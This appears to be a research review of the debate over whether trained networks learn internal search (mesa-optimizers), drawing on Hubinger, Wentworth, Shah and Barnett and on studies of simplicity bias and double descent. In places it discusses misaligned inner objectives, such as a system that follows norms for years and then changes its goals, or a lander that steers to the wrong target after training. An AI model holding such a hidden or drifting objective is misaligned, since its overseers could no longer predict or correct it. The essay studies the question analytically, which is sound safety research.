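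Wentworth also addressed the extra bits needed for each task. Efficient search needs heuristics, and if every new problem required its own, a general search procedure would grow as long as the bundle of rules it was meant to replace. Wentworth argued that a short procedure can generate heuristics. One such procedure, problem relaxation, drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the easier problem as a guide. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line to the exit, so a solver can first explore the directions that leave the shortest straight line to the exit. This one instruction gives a heuristic for any maze, which makes *k* in the formula above close to zero.

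Heuristics also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps a driver plan a trip between almost any two towns. A procedure that takes the start and end as inputs can also call itself on parts of a problem, such as finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento while planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. Among 1,000 places there are 499,500 pairs, and a single procedure plus a map covers all of them. Wentworth sees this reuse as a reason to expect a search that can take many goals rather than one built for a single objective.

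These additions partly changed the mind of at least one critic, who wrote *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. In a comment, the critic called the existence of general ways to generate heuristics a strong argument and became substantially more inclined to expect search of this kind in trained networks, but maintained that the compression argument itself was wrong for current networks.

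### What the argument still needs

The argument works only if training favors short descriptions in particular. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when written as code from the number of parameters the network uses to implement it, and the two can differ. When Filan asked Hubinger in which "languages" optimizers are simple, such as the size of the weights or the number of layers, Hubinger answered "I don't know". Hubinger guessed that writing a search procedure into a network's weights would not be that hard, but had no strong results showing that such a procedure would be simple by whatever measure training favors.

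Description length also doesn't measure how long a program runs. A program that tries every possible list of 300 turns until one reaches the exit could be even shorter than the solver that marks cells, but it might need 2³⁰⁰ attempts. The shortest program for a task can be one that no computer could finish running. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on run time to work against search, so the argument holds only if this penalty is small compared with the reduction in length.

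Finally, a compact algorithm doesn't have to be a search. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as one example of a policy that exploits the general features of a task instead of memorizing answers. Another such policy is to keep the right hand on the wall of a maze. Where that rule works, its length doesn't grow with the number of mazes, and it may well be shorter than the solver.

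## The case for trained heuristics

A network can get through many mazes without searching by using a learned heuristic, such as following one wall. In June 2019, in the comments under the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, Rohin Shah claimed that "just heuristics" were enough for any level of performance, given a large enough network and enough training. He accepted that a programmer could always strengthen such a network by adding a small hand-written search, and he expected the best program at any given budget to have one. Hubinger replied in the same thread, and the two disagreed about what training would produce inside the network.

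### What a search has to know

Shah objected that run-time search helps only if the network evaluates its options correctly. Small errors add up quickly. If a network predicts each step of a plan correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it gets a 20-step plan entirely right 82% of the time and a 100-step plan only 37% of the time.

Errors about value do a different kind of damage, because search chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose one option in a hundred is bad but the network mistakenly rates it as excellent. A network that compares three options has about a 3% chance of encountering such an option, while one that compares a thousand is nearly certain to encounter one and will probably choose it. A heuristic can also be wrong, but it doesn't favor overrated options in this way.

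Shah pointed out that AlphaZero avoids much of this problem. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, but its programmers gave it the rules. Its hand-written tree search can therefore compute exactly which moves are legal, what the board looks like after each one, and who has won. Shah thought this was why the search generalized correctly. He didn't know what would happen if AlphaZero had to learn the rules as well.

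OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Both programs had to learn how their games worked, and both played without a hand-written search. Shah took this as a sign that it was still better to do most of the optimization in training. He allowed that both networks might contain a learned search that nobody could see. That is a large concession, because the lack of a hand-written search doesn't rule out a learned one.

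DeepMind answered Shah's question about the rules later in 2019 with MuZero, which learns its own model of a game from experience and runs a tree search inside that model. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Training can therefore produce a model accurate enough for search, at least in games that a program can play millions of times. Programmers wrote MuZero's search algorithm, however, so its success removes one obstacle to learned search but doesn't show that training would produce such an algorithm.

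### AlphaZero without its tree search

Hubinger and colleagues had named Go, chess and shogi as games where pure heuristics are no longer enough. They thought that if a straightforward deep Q-network (DQN) could play chess well, it would plausibly have learned something like a tree search. A DQN estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, without any built-in simulation of later moves.

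Shah objected that a DQN with enough time and memory turns into a lookup table, which could hold the perfect chess policy. Hubinger added a footnote limiting the claim to "reasonable computational constraints", which excludes the lookup table because no real network could store a move for every chess position. But Shah also rejected the spirit of the claim. His intuition was that with enough capacity and training time ("say, all of the computing resources in the world today"), training could produce a very large bundle of heuristics that played chess well. He thought AlphaZero might already qualify without its tree search, and he would have bet that a larger network with more compute would keep improving without search.

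AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices. This is a form of amortization, which means optimizing during training so that a learned mapping can give the answer with little computation at run time.

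Shah had spent two minutes looking for a published rating of the network alone and found none. Hubinger believed that it played at the level of an International Master, the chess title one rank below grandmaster, which he called very good but not superhuman. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) gives such a rating for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. The rating is on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much.

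| Program | Elo rating | Expected score of the network alone against it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | 50% |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 | 37% |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 | 2% |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 | about 1 in 200,000 |

The network's Go rating fits Hubinger's description, though it can't confirm a chess title. The network alone played nearly as well as a program that had used search to beat a professional, but far worse than the program that beat Lee Sedol. The rating also supports Shah's guess that the network would be very good. The hand-written search added 2,130 points to that particular network, which is the difference between the first and last rows.

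Hubinger suspected that AlphaZero's network already did some search internally, and that it would have to do more to match the full program, which also uses a hand-built search. Shah replied that if the network was doing something like a tree search, a larger version trained the same way would no longer do so. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggested that building a strong search into a system by hand might reduce the benefit of learning one. This weighs a little against Hubinger's view, because AlphaZero's network had such a search beside it throughout training.

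A network's rating measures how well it plays, so it can't show whether the network learned to search or relies on heuristics. Only examining the network's internals can show that, and researchers have since looked for signs of look-ahead inside networks that play chess without a hand-written search.

Hubinger also thought that much depended on what "perform well" meant. In his view, heuristics do pretty well in a diverse environment, adding some optimization does better, and adding more optimization keeps helping. Shah answered that his own claim didn't depend much on the threshold, because it covered every level of performance.

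### The hash game

Another commenter offered a game as a counterexample. Two players start with an empty string. In each turn, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash. Player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns.

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any string into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one letter scrambles the result, and nobody knows an easier way to predict an output bit than running the function. A position therefore gives no visible hint about which letter is better. To find out, a player has to work out what happens after each letter.

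As stated, though, the game doesn't require search. Every game starts from the same empty string, and ten turns with two choices each allow only 1,024 different games. One player can always force a win and needs to store at most 62 moves to do it. Training could put those moves into a small network.

The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which is much harder for heuristics. With 256-bit starting strings, there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, too many to store in a table. A network that picks letters without computing any hashes wins half its games. If it computes the result of "A" before the last turn and plays "B" when "A" loses, it wins 75%. Looking two letters ahead gives it four endings to choose from and a 94% win rate, and looking three letters ahead gives it eight endings and a 99.6% win rate.

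Shah agreed that heuristics wouldn't work on this game, but said he had meant the claim to apply to "realistic" tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. Later in the thread he became less sure that a network couldn't learn the one-player version, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it got some accuracy without memorizing everything. That seems unlikely unless the network learns to compute the hash, which takes 64 sequential rounds of scrambling. A network that has learned half the rounds still guesses no better than chance, so gradient descent gets no signal for learning the rest. Search easily beats heuristics on this game, but training may well find neither.

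Restricting the claim to realistic tasks weakens it more than it might seem. Realistic tasks are naturally defined as those where similar situations call for similar actions, since that lets a rule learned in one situation work in the next. But then the claim is nearly true by definition. People also do ordinary work that doesn't fit this definition, such as recovering a password from its hash, which requires trying candidates.

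Some games lie between chess and the hash game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, point out that strong play need not be perfect, and study the gap in Connect Four and Chomp, where play can be compared with exact solutions. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. Perfect play depends on each position's Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number that doesn't belong to any position one move away. The numbers of those positions depend on the positions after them, so the direct way to calculate a Grundy number is to look ahead. A network that doesn't look ahead needs to find some regularity in the numbers, and a bundle of heuristics could play Chomp well long before it played perfectly.

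Another commenter proposed machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard without search. Shah replied that, depending on how loosely one defines "search", humans learn reasonably well without it, and so do networks trained to learn. Following a gradient didn't seem like search to him. Reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, did seem like search when rewards are rare, but he doubted that this method would get very far by itself.

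The other commenter described watching a child play logic puzzles. She starts a new game with a lot of trial and error and backtracking, much like a tree search. Then she recognizes solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes immediately, until the puzzles get harder and she goes back to trial and error. Shah accepted that simulating actions counts as search for someone who knows the rules, but said that people usually don't have a good model of the system and need something else. The child's case suggests that one learner can use both heuristics and search. She turns search into heuristics at each level, and searches again when the heuristics stop working. If real tasks keep bringing new levels of difficulty, a network that has only the heuristics will keep getting stuck until it gets more training.

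### Abilities without a separate objective

When the other commenter asked why any of this mattered, Shah described the systems he expected training to produce. Like mesa-optimizers, they would have broad capabilities that they could use in fairly new domains, but they wouldn't consist of "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it.

A chess program with a hand-written search has separate parts for its goal and its search. A programmer who wants it to lose as fast as possible can reverse the scoring function and leave the search alone. A bundle of heuristics has no separate scoring function to reverse. The tic-tac-toe rule "take the center if it is open" combines know-how with a goal, so making the bundle play to lose would require changing every rule.

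This affects behavior outside training. If a network has an explicit mesa-objective, one can ask what it would pursue in a new environment. For a bundle of rules that happened to agree in training, that question may have no single answer, because the rules may favor different actions. Shah wasn't sure what would happen then, but thought it weakened Hubinger and colleagues' account.

Asked for an example, Shah gave humans, who don't seem to optimize for one objective and often appear to change theirs. Someone might want a family at first and later decide that public service is more fulfilling. He suspected this messy design was more efficient than a clean one, mostly because humans and animals have it, but he wasn't sure. He thought a training process more interpretable than evolution might push toward a clean separation. The other commenter, concerned about safety, said that if the clean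 design were only slightly less efficient, developers could use transparency tools to force it, while an AI as messy as a human might follow norms for years and then change its mind. Shah said he was only forecasting, and that messy systems could be more dangerous because their objectives change, or safer because people could persuade them to adopt better ones.

He was less opposed to learned optimization than the thread suggests. In his Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that it was unclear whether mesa-optimizers would arise in practice, but quite likely that they would if developers built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an interview with AI Impacts that August, he put the chance of this at about 70% if AGI came within two decades from roughly current techniques. He described the result as an inner optimizer with a "mishmash" of heuristics that point in a particular direction. Trained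 networks of the time seemed to him to execute heuristics that had correlated with high reward, much as animals carry out behaviors that evolution rewarded, without themselves aiming to reproduce.

So Shah used "mesa-optimizer" more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues did. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful systems would meet their strict definition, and in the newsletter he put most of what people call intelligence on the control side of Demski's distinction between selection and control.

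*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a later forum post, gives a similar account, comparing a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably can't run a sophisticated tree search in that time and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. The post recommends looking inside networks for a messy stack of heuristics with search-like abilities rather than a clean tree search.

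### An agent that switches between routines

In January 2020 Matthew Barnett, who had already argued that the term "mesa-optimizer" was too narrow, tried to show that a very capable system could pursue the wrong thing without using search. His agent repeatedly observes the world, decides which of several states the world is in, and carries out the routine for that state.

His example is a simulated lunar lander. In training, the landing pad is always red, although two flags actually mark it. The agent learns to fire its thrusters slightly unevenly when red ground is to the left or right, and evenly when red ground is directly below. When it meets a blue pad and a red crater after training, it steers skillfully to the crater instead of the pad, without ever comparing plans or scoring outcomes.

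A lander agent with three rules isn't very competent, so Barnett imagined a larger version that could call on a vast array of subroutines, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". He saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent.

One commenter questioned whether the fastest route to Paris could be computed without search. For Barnett's example to work, the commenter thought, neither the individual subroutines nor the subroutines together could search over actions. The commenter thought a huge lookup table could meet that condition in principle, but probably couldn't compete with agents that search at least as much as humans do. The commenter also asked why humans evolved to search if bundles of heuristics worked equally well in the complex environments where humans evolved.

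Barnett replied that the agent did use search, but that the search didn't cause the failure. The misaligned part was the outer loop, which picked the routine. The commenter, who had read the post as describing agents with no search at all, accepted this and withdrew the objection.

Hubinger objected on different grounds. He saw the agent as just an optimizer with a switch statement that determined its objective, and he thought an objective with several cases was perfectly natural. Barnett asked what objective a person would be maximizing if their instructions were to become a doctor if a coin came up heads and a lawyer if it came up tails. He argued that one could invent an objective for that person, but it would explain no more than the instructions did. Hubinger thought researchers could understand a fixed switch quite easily, and worried more about an agent whose objective and optimization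 change each other in a loop, as seems to happen in humans. He still expected dangerous capabilities to require optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain" about that.

Barnett's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Shah defended in June. It shows that a simple rule outside any search can encode a misdirected goal. But the impressive version of the agent relies on subroutines for its competence, and the ones Barnett names are most naturally understood as searches. If training produced that agent, it would have produced learned search. Shah agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics, but noted that people with other intuitions hadn't found the argument convincing.

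Hubinger and colleagues had also suggested that search could arise as one component of a network. People often optimize, so a network that has to predict them may learn to reason about optimization and reuse the same machinery for its own decisions. A commenter remarked that such a network would contain an optimizer without being one. Another doubted that the network would reuse the machinery, because being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. Arithmetic is a closer comparison, but the commenter thought that even there, reasoning about the rules might use different machinery from doing a sum.

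### How much capacity and training this takes

Shah's claim assumes that developers can keep adding parameters and training as tasks become more varied. In the toy model of task diversity, a network without search has to divide its tuning among all the instances. It can reach any level of performance, but the training required grows in proportion to the number of instances. If the instances share much of their policy, the required training grows more slowly, and Shah's claim becomes far more plausible.

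In the August interview with AI Impacts, though, Shah doubted that gradient descent could do this much without producing a mesa-optimizer. The two claims are consistent if the June claim is about what heuristics could do with unlimited resources and the August claim is about what training will do with the resources it has. But on that reading, the June claim gives little guidance about real networks unless their training budgets are large for their tasks.

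His prediction that a larger network would search less needs a further assumption about how training uses spare parameters. One possible reason for the prediction is that a large network has room for separate rules, so it doesn't have to compress as a small one does. Another is that gradient descent adds whichever rule lowers the loss soonest and doesn't need to replace existing rules while there is room for more. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* adds that a fixed budget of run-time computation might also favor a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

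Wentworth's counting argument conflicts with Shah's prediction. In the example with five mazes and 2,000 bits of parameters, 2²⁰⁰ times as many settings implement the solver as implement the stored routes. With 4,000 bits, the solver leaves 2,700 free and the stored routes leave 2,500, so the ratio is still 2²⁰⁰. If training picks among perfect solutions in proportion to how many settings implement them, enlarging the network does not make it search less. The prediction requires training to work differently, and the June thread contains no argument that it does.

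## Which kind of simplicity do networks prefer?

Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument and Wentworth's stronger version of it both depend on training favoring algorithms with short descriptions. Researchers have found a good deal of evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions. Whether this bias helps the case for learned search depends on what "simple" means, because a function can be simple in one sense and complicated in another.

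### Five measures of simplicity

In December 2019, John Maxwell, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that people who talk about simplicity in machine learning usually mean either smoothness or description length, and gave two examples where these differ. A random walk is smooth but takes a long description, while a tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth.

Suppose a curve starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each of 1,000 steps, depending on a coin flip. Describing this curve takes about 1,000 bits, one for each flip. A common measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input, and for this curve it is only 1. Another curve stays at 0 for ten steps, jumps to 1,000 for ten steps, and repeats. That sentence describes the curve completely, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

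Parameter norm measures the size of a network's weights, often as the sum of their squares. It is closer to smoothness than to description length. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, which output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, each unit bends the output curve at one point. A bend that changes the slope by *s* needs an incoming and an outgoing weight whose product has size *s*, so their squares add up to at least 2*s*. The random walk changes slope by 2 at about half of its steps, for a total of about 1,000, so it needs a sum of squares of about 2,000. The square wave has about 100 jumps, each of which changes the slope by 1,000 twice, so it needs about 400,000. A penalty on large weights therefore favors the random walk by a factor of 200, although the random walk has a far longer description.

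Circuit size is the number of elementary operations, such as AND, OR and NOT, in the smallest circuit that computes a function. It differs most from description length when a program repeats itself, because a loop appears once in the program's text but a circuit must contain every round. For example, the maze solver that marks cells outward from the entrance can run on a 60 × 60 grid of open and blocked cells. In each round, it marks a cell if the cell is open and either the cell or one of its four neighbors is already marked, which takes five operations. One round over 3,600 cells takes 18,000 operations, so a route of 1,000 steps takes 18 million. The solver's text took only about 1,300 bits. Doubling each side of the grid can make the circuit 16 times larger but leaves the text unchanged.

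Wentworth's counting argument uses a function's share of parameter space, which is the probability that a network with random weights computes that function. This share depends on the architecture, and researchers usually have to estimate it by sampling.

Researchers also use other measures, such as how many straight pieces a network's function has, or whether it consists of slow or rapid waves. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes such measures as not equivalent, but by most of them, trained networks compute functions much simpler than the most complicated ones their architecture allows.

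### Maxwell's objection

Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) defended the relevance of the compression argument to large networks. In a comment on the post, Maxwell pointed out that the case for mesa-optimizers seems to be about description length, while gradient descent may favor smoothness. Some common techniques affect only one of the two. A penalty on squared weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description. Quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values, only shortens the description.

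Maxwell thought that a bias toward smooth functions didn't imply a bias toward mesa-optimizers, even though smooth functions tend to be compressible. Mesa-optimizers and the functions that gradient descent finds could both be subsets of the compressible functions without overlapping.

Maxwell also distinguished between a network that does the compressing and one that someone else could compress. A search procedure handles new situations because it applies the same general method everywhere. Suppose a network instead learned many local rules that together produce shortest routes in its training mazes. A short program could produce the same routes, but the network doesn't contain that program, so there is little reason to expect it to act like the program in a very different maze.

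Maxwell did expect description length to matter in the long run, since an artificial general intelligence would need to eliminate redundancies in its thinking to stay competitive. He was also less confident that the objection applied to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. Nobody in the thread answered the objection. It means that evidence for "simplicity bias" supports learned search only if the bias is toward the right kind of simplicity, though it doesn't show that the two subsets fail to overlap.

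### Larger networks and double descent

Hubinger's post relied on double descent, in which error on new examples can fall, rise and fall again as a network gets larger or trains for longer. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after giving 15% of the training pictures wrong labels. Error peaked around the width at which a network could only just fit every training example, and fell again for wider networks. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, showed a similar peak when trained to translate German into English.

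Their informal explanation is that a network at the peak has effectively only one way to fit the data. Suppose a quantity is always 0, but two noisy measurements give 1 at *x* = 1 and −1 at *x* = 1.1. Only one straight line passes through both points, and it predicts −19 at *x* = 2. A curve with more adjustable parameters can pass through both points and stay near 0 elsewhere. When many perfect fits exist, the inductive bias of training determines which one it produces.

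Hubinger compared small and large networks that all fit the training data perfectly. The larger ones do better on new examples, so Hubinger argued that they must fit gradient descent's inductive bias better. If that bias is roughly toward simplicity, the larger networks are simpler. Hubinger doubted that their full description is shorter, because weights contain a lot of noise. The claim was about "essential complexity", the complexity that remains after ignoring the noise.

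The number of parameters is a poor guide to how well a network generalizes. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Shah predicted that a larger AlphaZero-style network would search less, but if larger networks find more compressed solutions, as Hubinger inferred, increasing a network's size should favor search.

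Matthew Barnett asked whether the claim meant that a person's mental model of a dog should be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger replied that the claim was about networks trained on the same data, and that people learn from far more data than any machine learning model of the time did.

Shah drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He was more confident that larger models are more complex, and inferred that something crazy was going on with double descent. He accepted that the effect was real in some situations, but doubted that it occurred in the vast majority of realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, with too few parameters to fit all their data. Hubinger's claim covers only networks with zero training error, so it would not apply to such systems. Shah didn't think this undermined the case for mesa-optimization, since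 humans are also underparameterized and still count as mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues also had a separate argument that would cover these systems, which is that a network with limited capacity performs better if it compresses, whatever its bias.

A commenter called samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when developers train far longer than necessary. Samsamoa argued that if they stop once performance on held-out examples stops improving, larger networks get steadily better and there is no peak. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but thought double descent still showed that larger models have better inductive biases. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the effect often disappears with optimal early stopping, although it persisted in one of their settings with correct labels.

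Their experiments are weaker evidence for Hubinger's claim on AXRP that training past a perfect fit leads to simpler solutions. That claim relies on double descent over training time, which, according to the paper's summary, occurs only when some training labels are wrong. When the labels were correct, test error sometimes peaked as network size increased, but never as training continued.

Double descent also doesn't show which kind of simplicity networks prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in a model whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the final weights, starting from zero. In such a model, gradient descent moves toward the perfect fit with the smallest weights. The two-weight network that scores doors and red objects did the same when it started from (0, 0), and it learned a mixture instead of the shorter rule "is it a door?". A bias toward small weights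 can therefore produce double descent without any preference for short programs.

In a footnote, Hubinger argued that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, Occam's razor implies that the better one is simpler. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) criticizes explanations that postulate a bias toward simplicity to account for good generalization, because they presuppose that simpler solutions are better. Hubinger's inference relies on the same assumption. Testing that assumption requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how well the network performs.

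### What networks with random weights compute

Hubinger and colleagues cited *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) as evidence of an implicit simplicity bias. Its main experiment involved no training. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and one output of 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers chose the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

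If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no function twice. Instead, some appeared again and again. The researchers estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low when a string contains many repeated pieces. Every high-probability function had low complexity. The results fit a bound from information theory,

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

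where *P*(*f*) is the probability of function *f*, *K*(*f*) is its estimated complexity, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. If *a* is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the maximum probability. The bound only limits how common complex functions can be, so a simple function may still be rare.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried the size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function, which resembles circuit size, and two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, which resemble smoothness. All of them correlated with probability. Among these small functions, the different kinds of simplicity therefore tend to go together, which weakens Maxwell's suggestion that the connection is an unexamined premise. But this also means the experiment can't show which kind the networks are biased toward.

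For a larger test, the researchers sampled random weights for a four-layer image network and looked at its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images with a differently labeled point close by. This ratio measures something like smoothness, so the evidence from the more realistic network is about the kind of simplicity Maxwell thought was not enough.

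The functions are also small enough that each of the 2¹²⁸ fits in a 128-bit table, about a tenth the length of the 1,300-bit maze solver. A search procedure that long can't be the shortest description of any of them, so even a training process that always found the shortest program would not produce one here.

### Does gradient descent act like a random draw?

Findings about random weights apply to trained networks only if gradient descent tends to find the functions that random weights would produce. Wentworth's counting argument also depends on this assumption. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of training examples at each step. Joar Skalse coauthored both this paper and the 2019 paper on learned optimization.

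In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images from different random starting weights, stopping each time as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its labels for 100 test images. Networks that gave the same 100 labels counted as the same function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

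They compared how often training produced each function with the function's Bayesian probability, the chance that random weights produce it, given that they fit the training images. Random weights would practically never fit 10,000 images, so they estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two distributions were very similar. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, against 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's probability. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers also found a good correlation for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent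 network trained on movie reviews. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from the architecture and that the optimizer causes smaller differences.

This agreement is the most direct support for treating training as a random draw. But the networks average about two errors in 100 images, so the common functions differ mainly in which few images they get wrong. The agreement shows that gradient descent and random sampling produce networks that make similar mistakes on a task that is easy for both methods.

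The experiment also compares functions rather than the algorithms that compute them. Suppose a network outputs the shortest route through every maze of a given size. This function has a short description because a short solver exists, but the network might compute it with a large set of rules. A bias toward that function would make the network good at mazes but would not determine whether it searches.

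Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether random weights that fit the training data generalize as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, which was feasible only for training sets of up to 32 examples. These networks generalized worse than those trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used a simulation method from physics on much larger training sets and found that typical random solutions often generalized as well as trained ones or better.

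Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They trained three image networks, with between 75,958 and 151,862 two-valued weights, on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. To estimate how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy, they ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time. The walk avoided combinations it had already visited often, and how strongly it had to avoid each one indicated how many settings produced it.

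Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Training on more data may therefore be closer to a random draw, which would help Wentworth's argument because large AI systems train on enormous amounts of data. However, 600 images is far less than those systems use, and the comparison measured test accuracy, which doesn't show how the networks compute their answers.

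### Weakening the bias

In experiments of this kind, researchers could not easily change a network's simplicity bias, so some other property might have explained why it generalized well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to change the bias. They again used functions of seven inputs, but their network had ten layers of 40 units each, with tanh units instead of ReLU units. Random starting weights with a wider spread push such a network into what physicists call a chaotic regime, where the bias toward simple functions is weaker. They varied the spread, σ, from 1 to 8.

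They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random does no better on the test half than guessing. Networks with σ = 1 generalized much better than networks with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The networks with σ = 1 typically learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 learned more complex ones.

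There are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. In the network with σ = 1, the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, as 2^(−*K*), so every level of complexity has roughly the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the total would grow as 2^(0.1*K*), and functions with a complexity of 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those near zero. With σ = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network mostly produces complex ones because there are so many more of them.

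Wentworth's argument requires a probability that halves with each extra bit. The experiment would support the factor of 2²⁰⁰ in the five-maze example only if the pattern continued to descriptions over a thousand bits long and the Lempel-Ziv measure tracked program length.

The second condition probably fails for search. A Lempel-Ziv measure detects repeated pieces, and a list of routes through unrelated mazes has few of them, so the measure would rate the list almost as complex as a series of coin flips. The list has a short description only for someone who has the maze maps and knows that each route is the shortest one. The measure would therefore classify as complex the kind of function that search compresses best. The blog post's author agreed, in a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, a forum post about the earlier research, that Kolmogorov complexity (description length)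 was not the best measure for this work.

Mingard and colleagues also trained networks with layers 200 units wide on 1,000 images of digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Generalization again got worse as the spread of starting weights or the number of layers increased. These networks were too large for a full calculation, so the researchers argued by analogy with the small ones, and for the digits they measured complexity with the critical sample ratio. They thought recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably came largely from biases that the optimizer introduces, beyond the simplicity bias present before training. If so, studying random weights is least informative for large networks, which matter most for the debate about search.

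### Short rules that training struggles to find

Gradient descent can also fail to find a rule with a very short description. Suppose 20 switches are randomly on or off, and a lamp lights up if an odd number of three particular switches are on. The rule takes one sentence to describe, plus about 10 bits to specify which of the 1,140 possible sets of three switches matters. But knowing the positions of only one or two of those switches gives no information about the lamp. A network that has found two of the right switches still does no better than chance, so its error gives almost no sign that it is getting closer.

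This is an example of a *k*-parity problem. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts theoretical work by Abbe and colleagues on what two-layer networks can learn by gradient descent. The key condition is that the network can learn the function in steps, like a staircase. If the lamp's brightness depended partly on the first switch alone, partly on the first two together, and partly on all three, each discovery would reduce the error and make the next one easier. Parity has no such steps. Networks can still learn parity in some conditions, for example when the switches are not equally likely to be on or off, or when training uses a variant of gradient descent that follows only the sign of each slope.

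Parity is similar to Maxwell's square wave. Its description is short, but changing any one relevant switch always changes the answer. It poses the same difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues described for search procedures, which may not improve performance until a large part of them is in place. A search is easier for training to find than parity if a partial version is useful, such as looking one step ahead at a junction.

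A bias toward simplicity can also favor a heuristic over a more complicated rule that works better. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which either of two features was enough to classify the data. A single cut along the first feature separated the classes, while the second required dividing the data into three slabs. Networks relied on the first feature, even when it left a narrower gap between the classes. Similarly, if following the right-hand wall works in every training maze, this bias would favor that rule over a solver that also handles mazes with free-standing blocks.

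### Training as a search for small circuits

Parameter norm may have more to do with computation than Maxwell's comparison suggests. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studied ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot measured their complexity with roughly a sum of the sizes of the weights, giving more importance to weights that affect the output more. For functions whose circuits must grow rapidly as the required precision increases, Jacot proved that networks with low complexity correspond approximately to small circuits. The correspondence is loose, since the network with the lowest complexity may yield a circuit as large as the square of the smallest one, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 operations, the network's could have a million.

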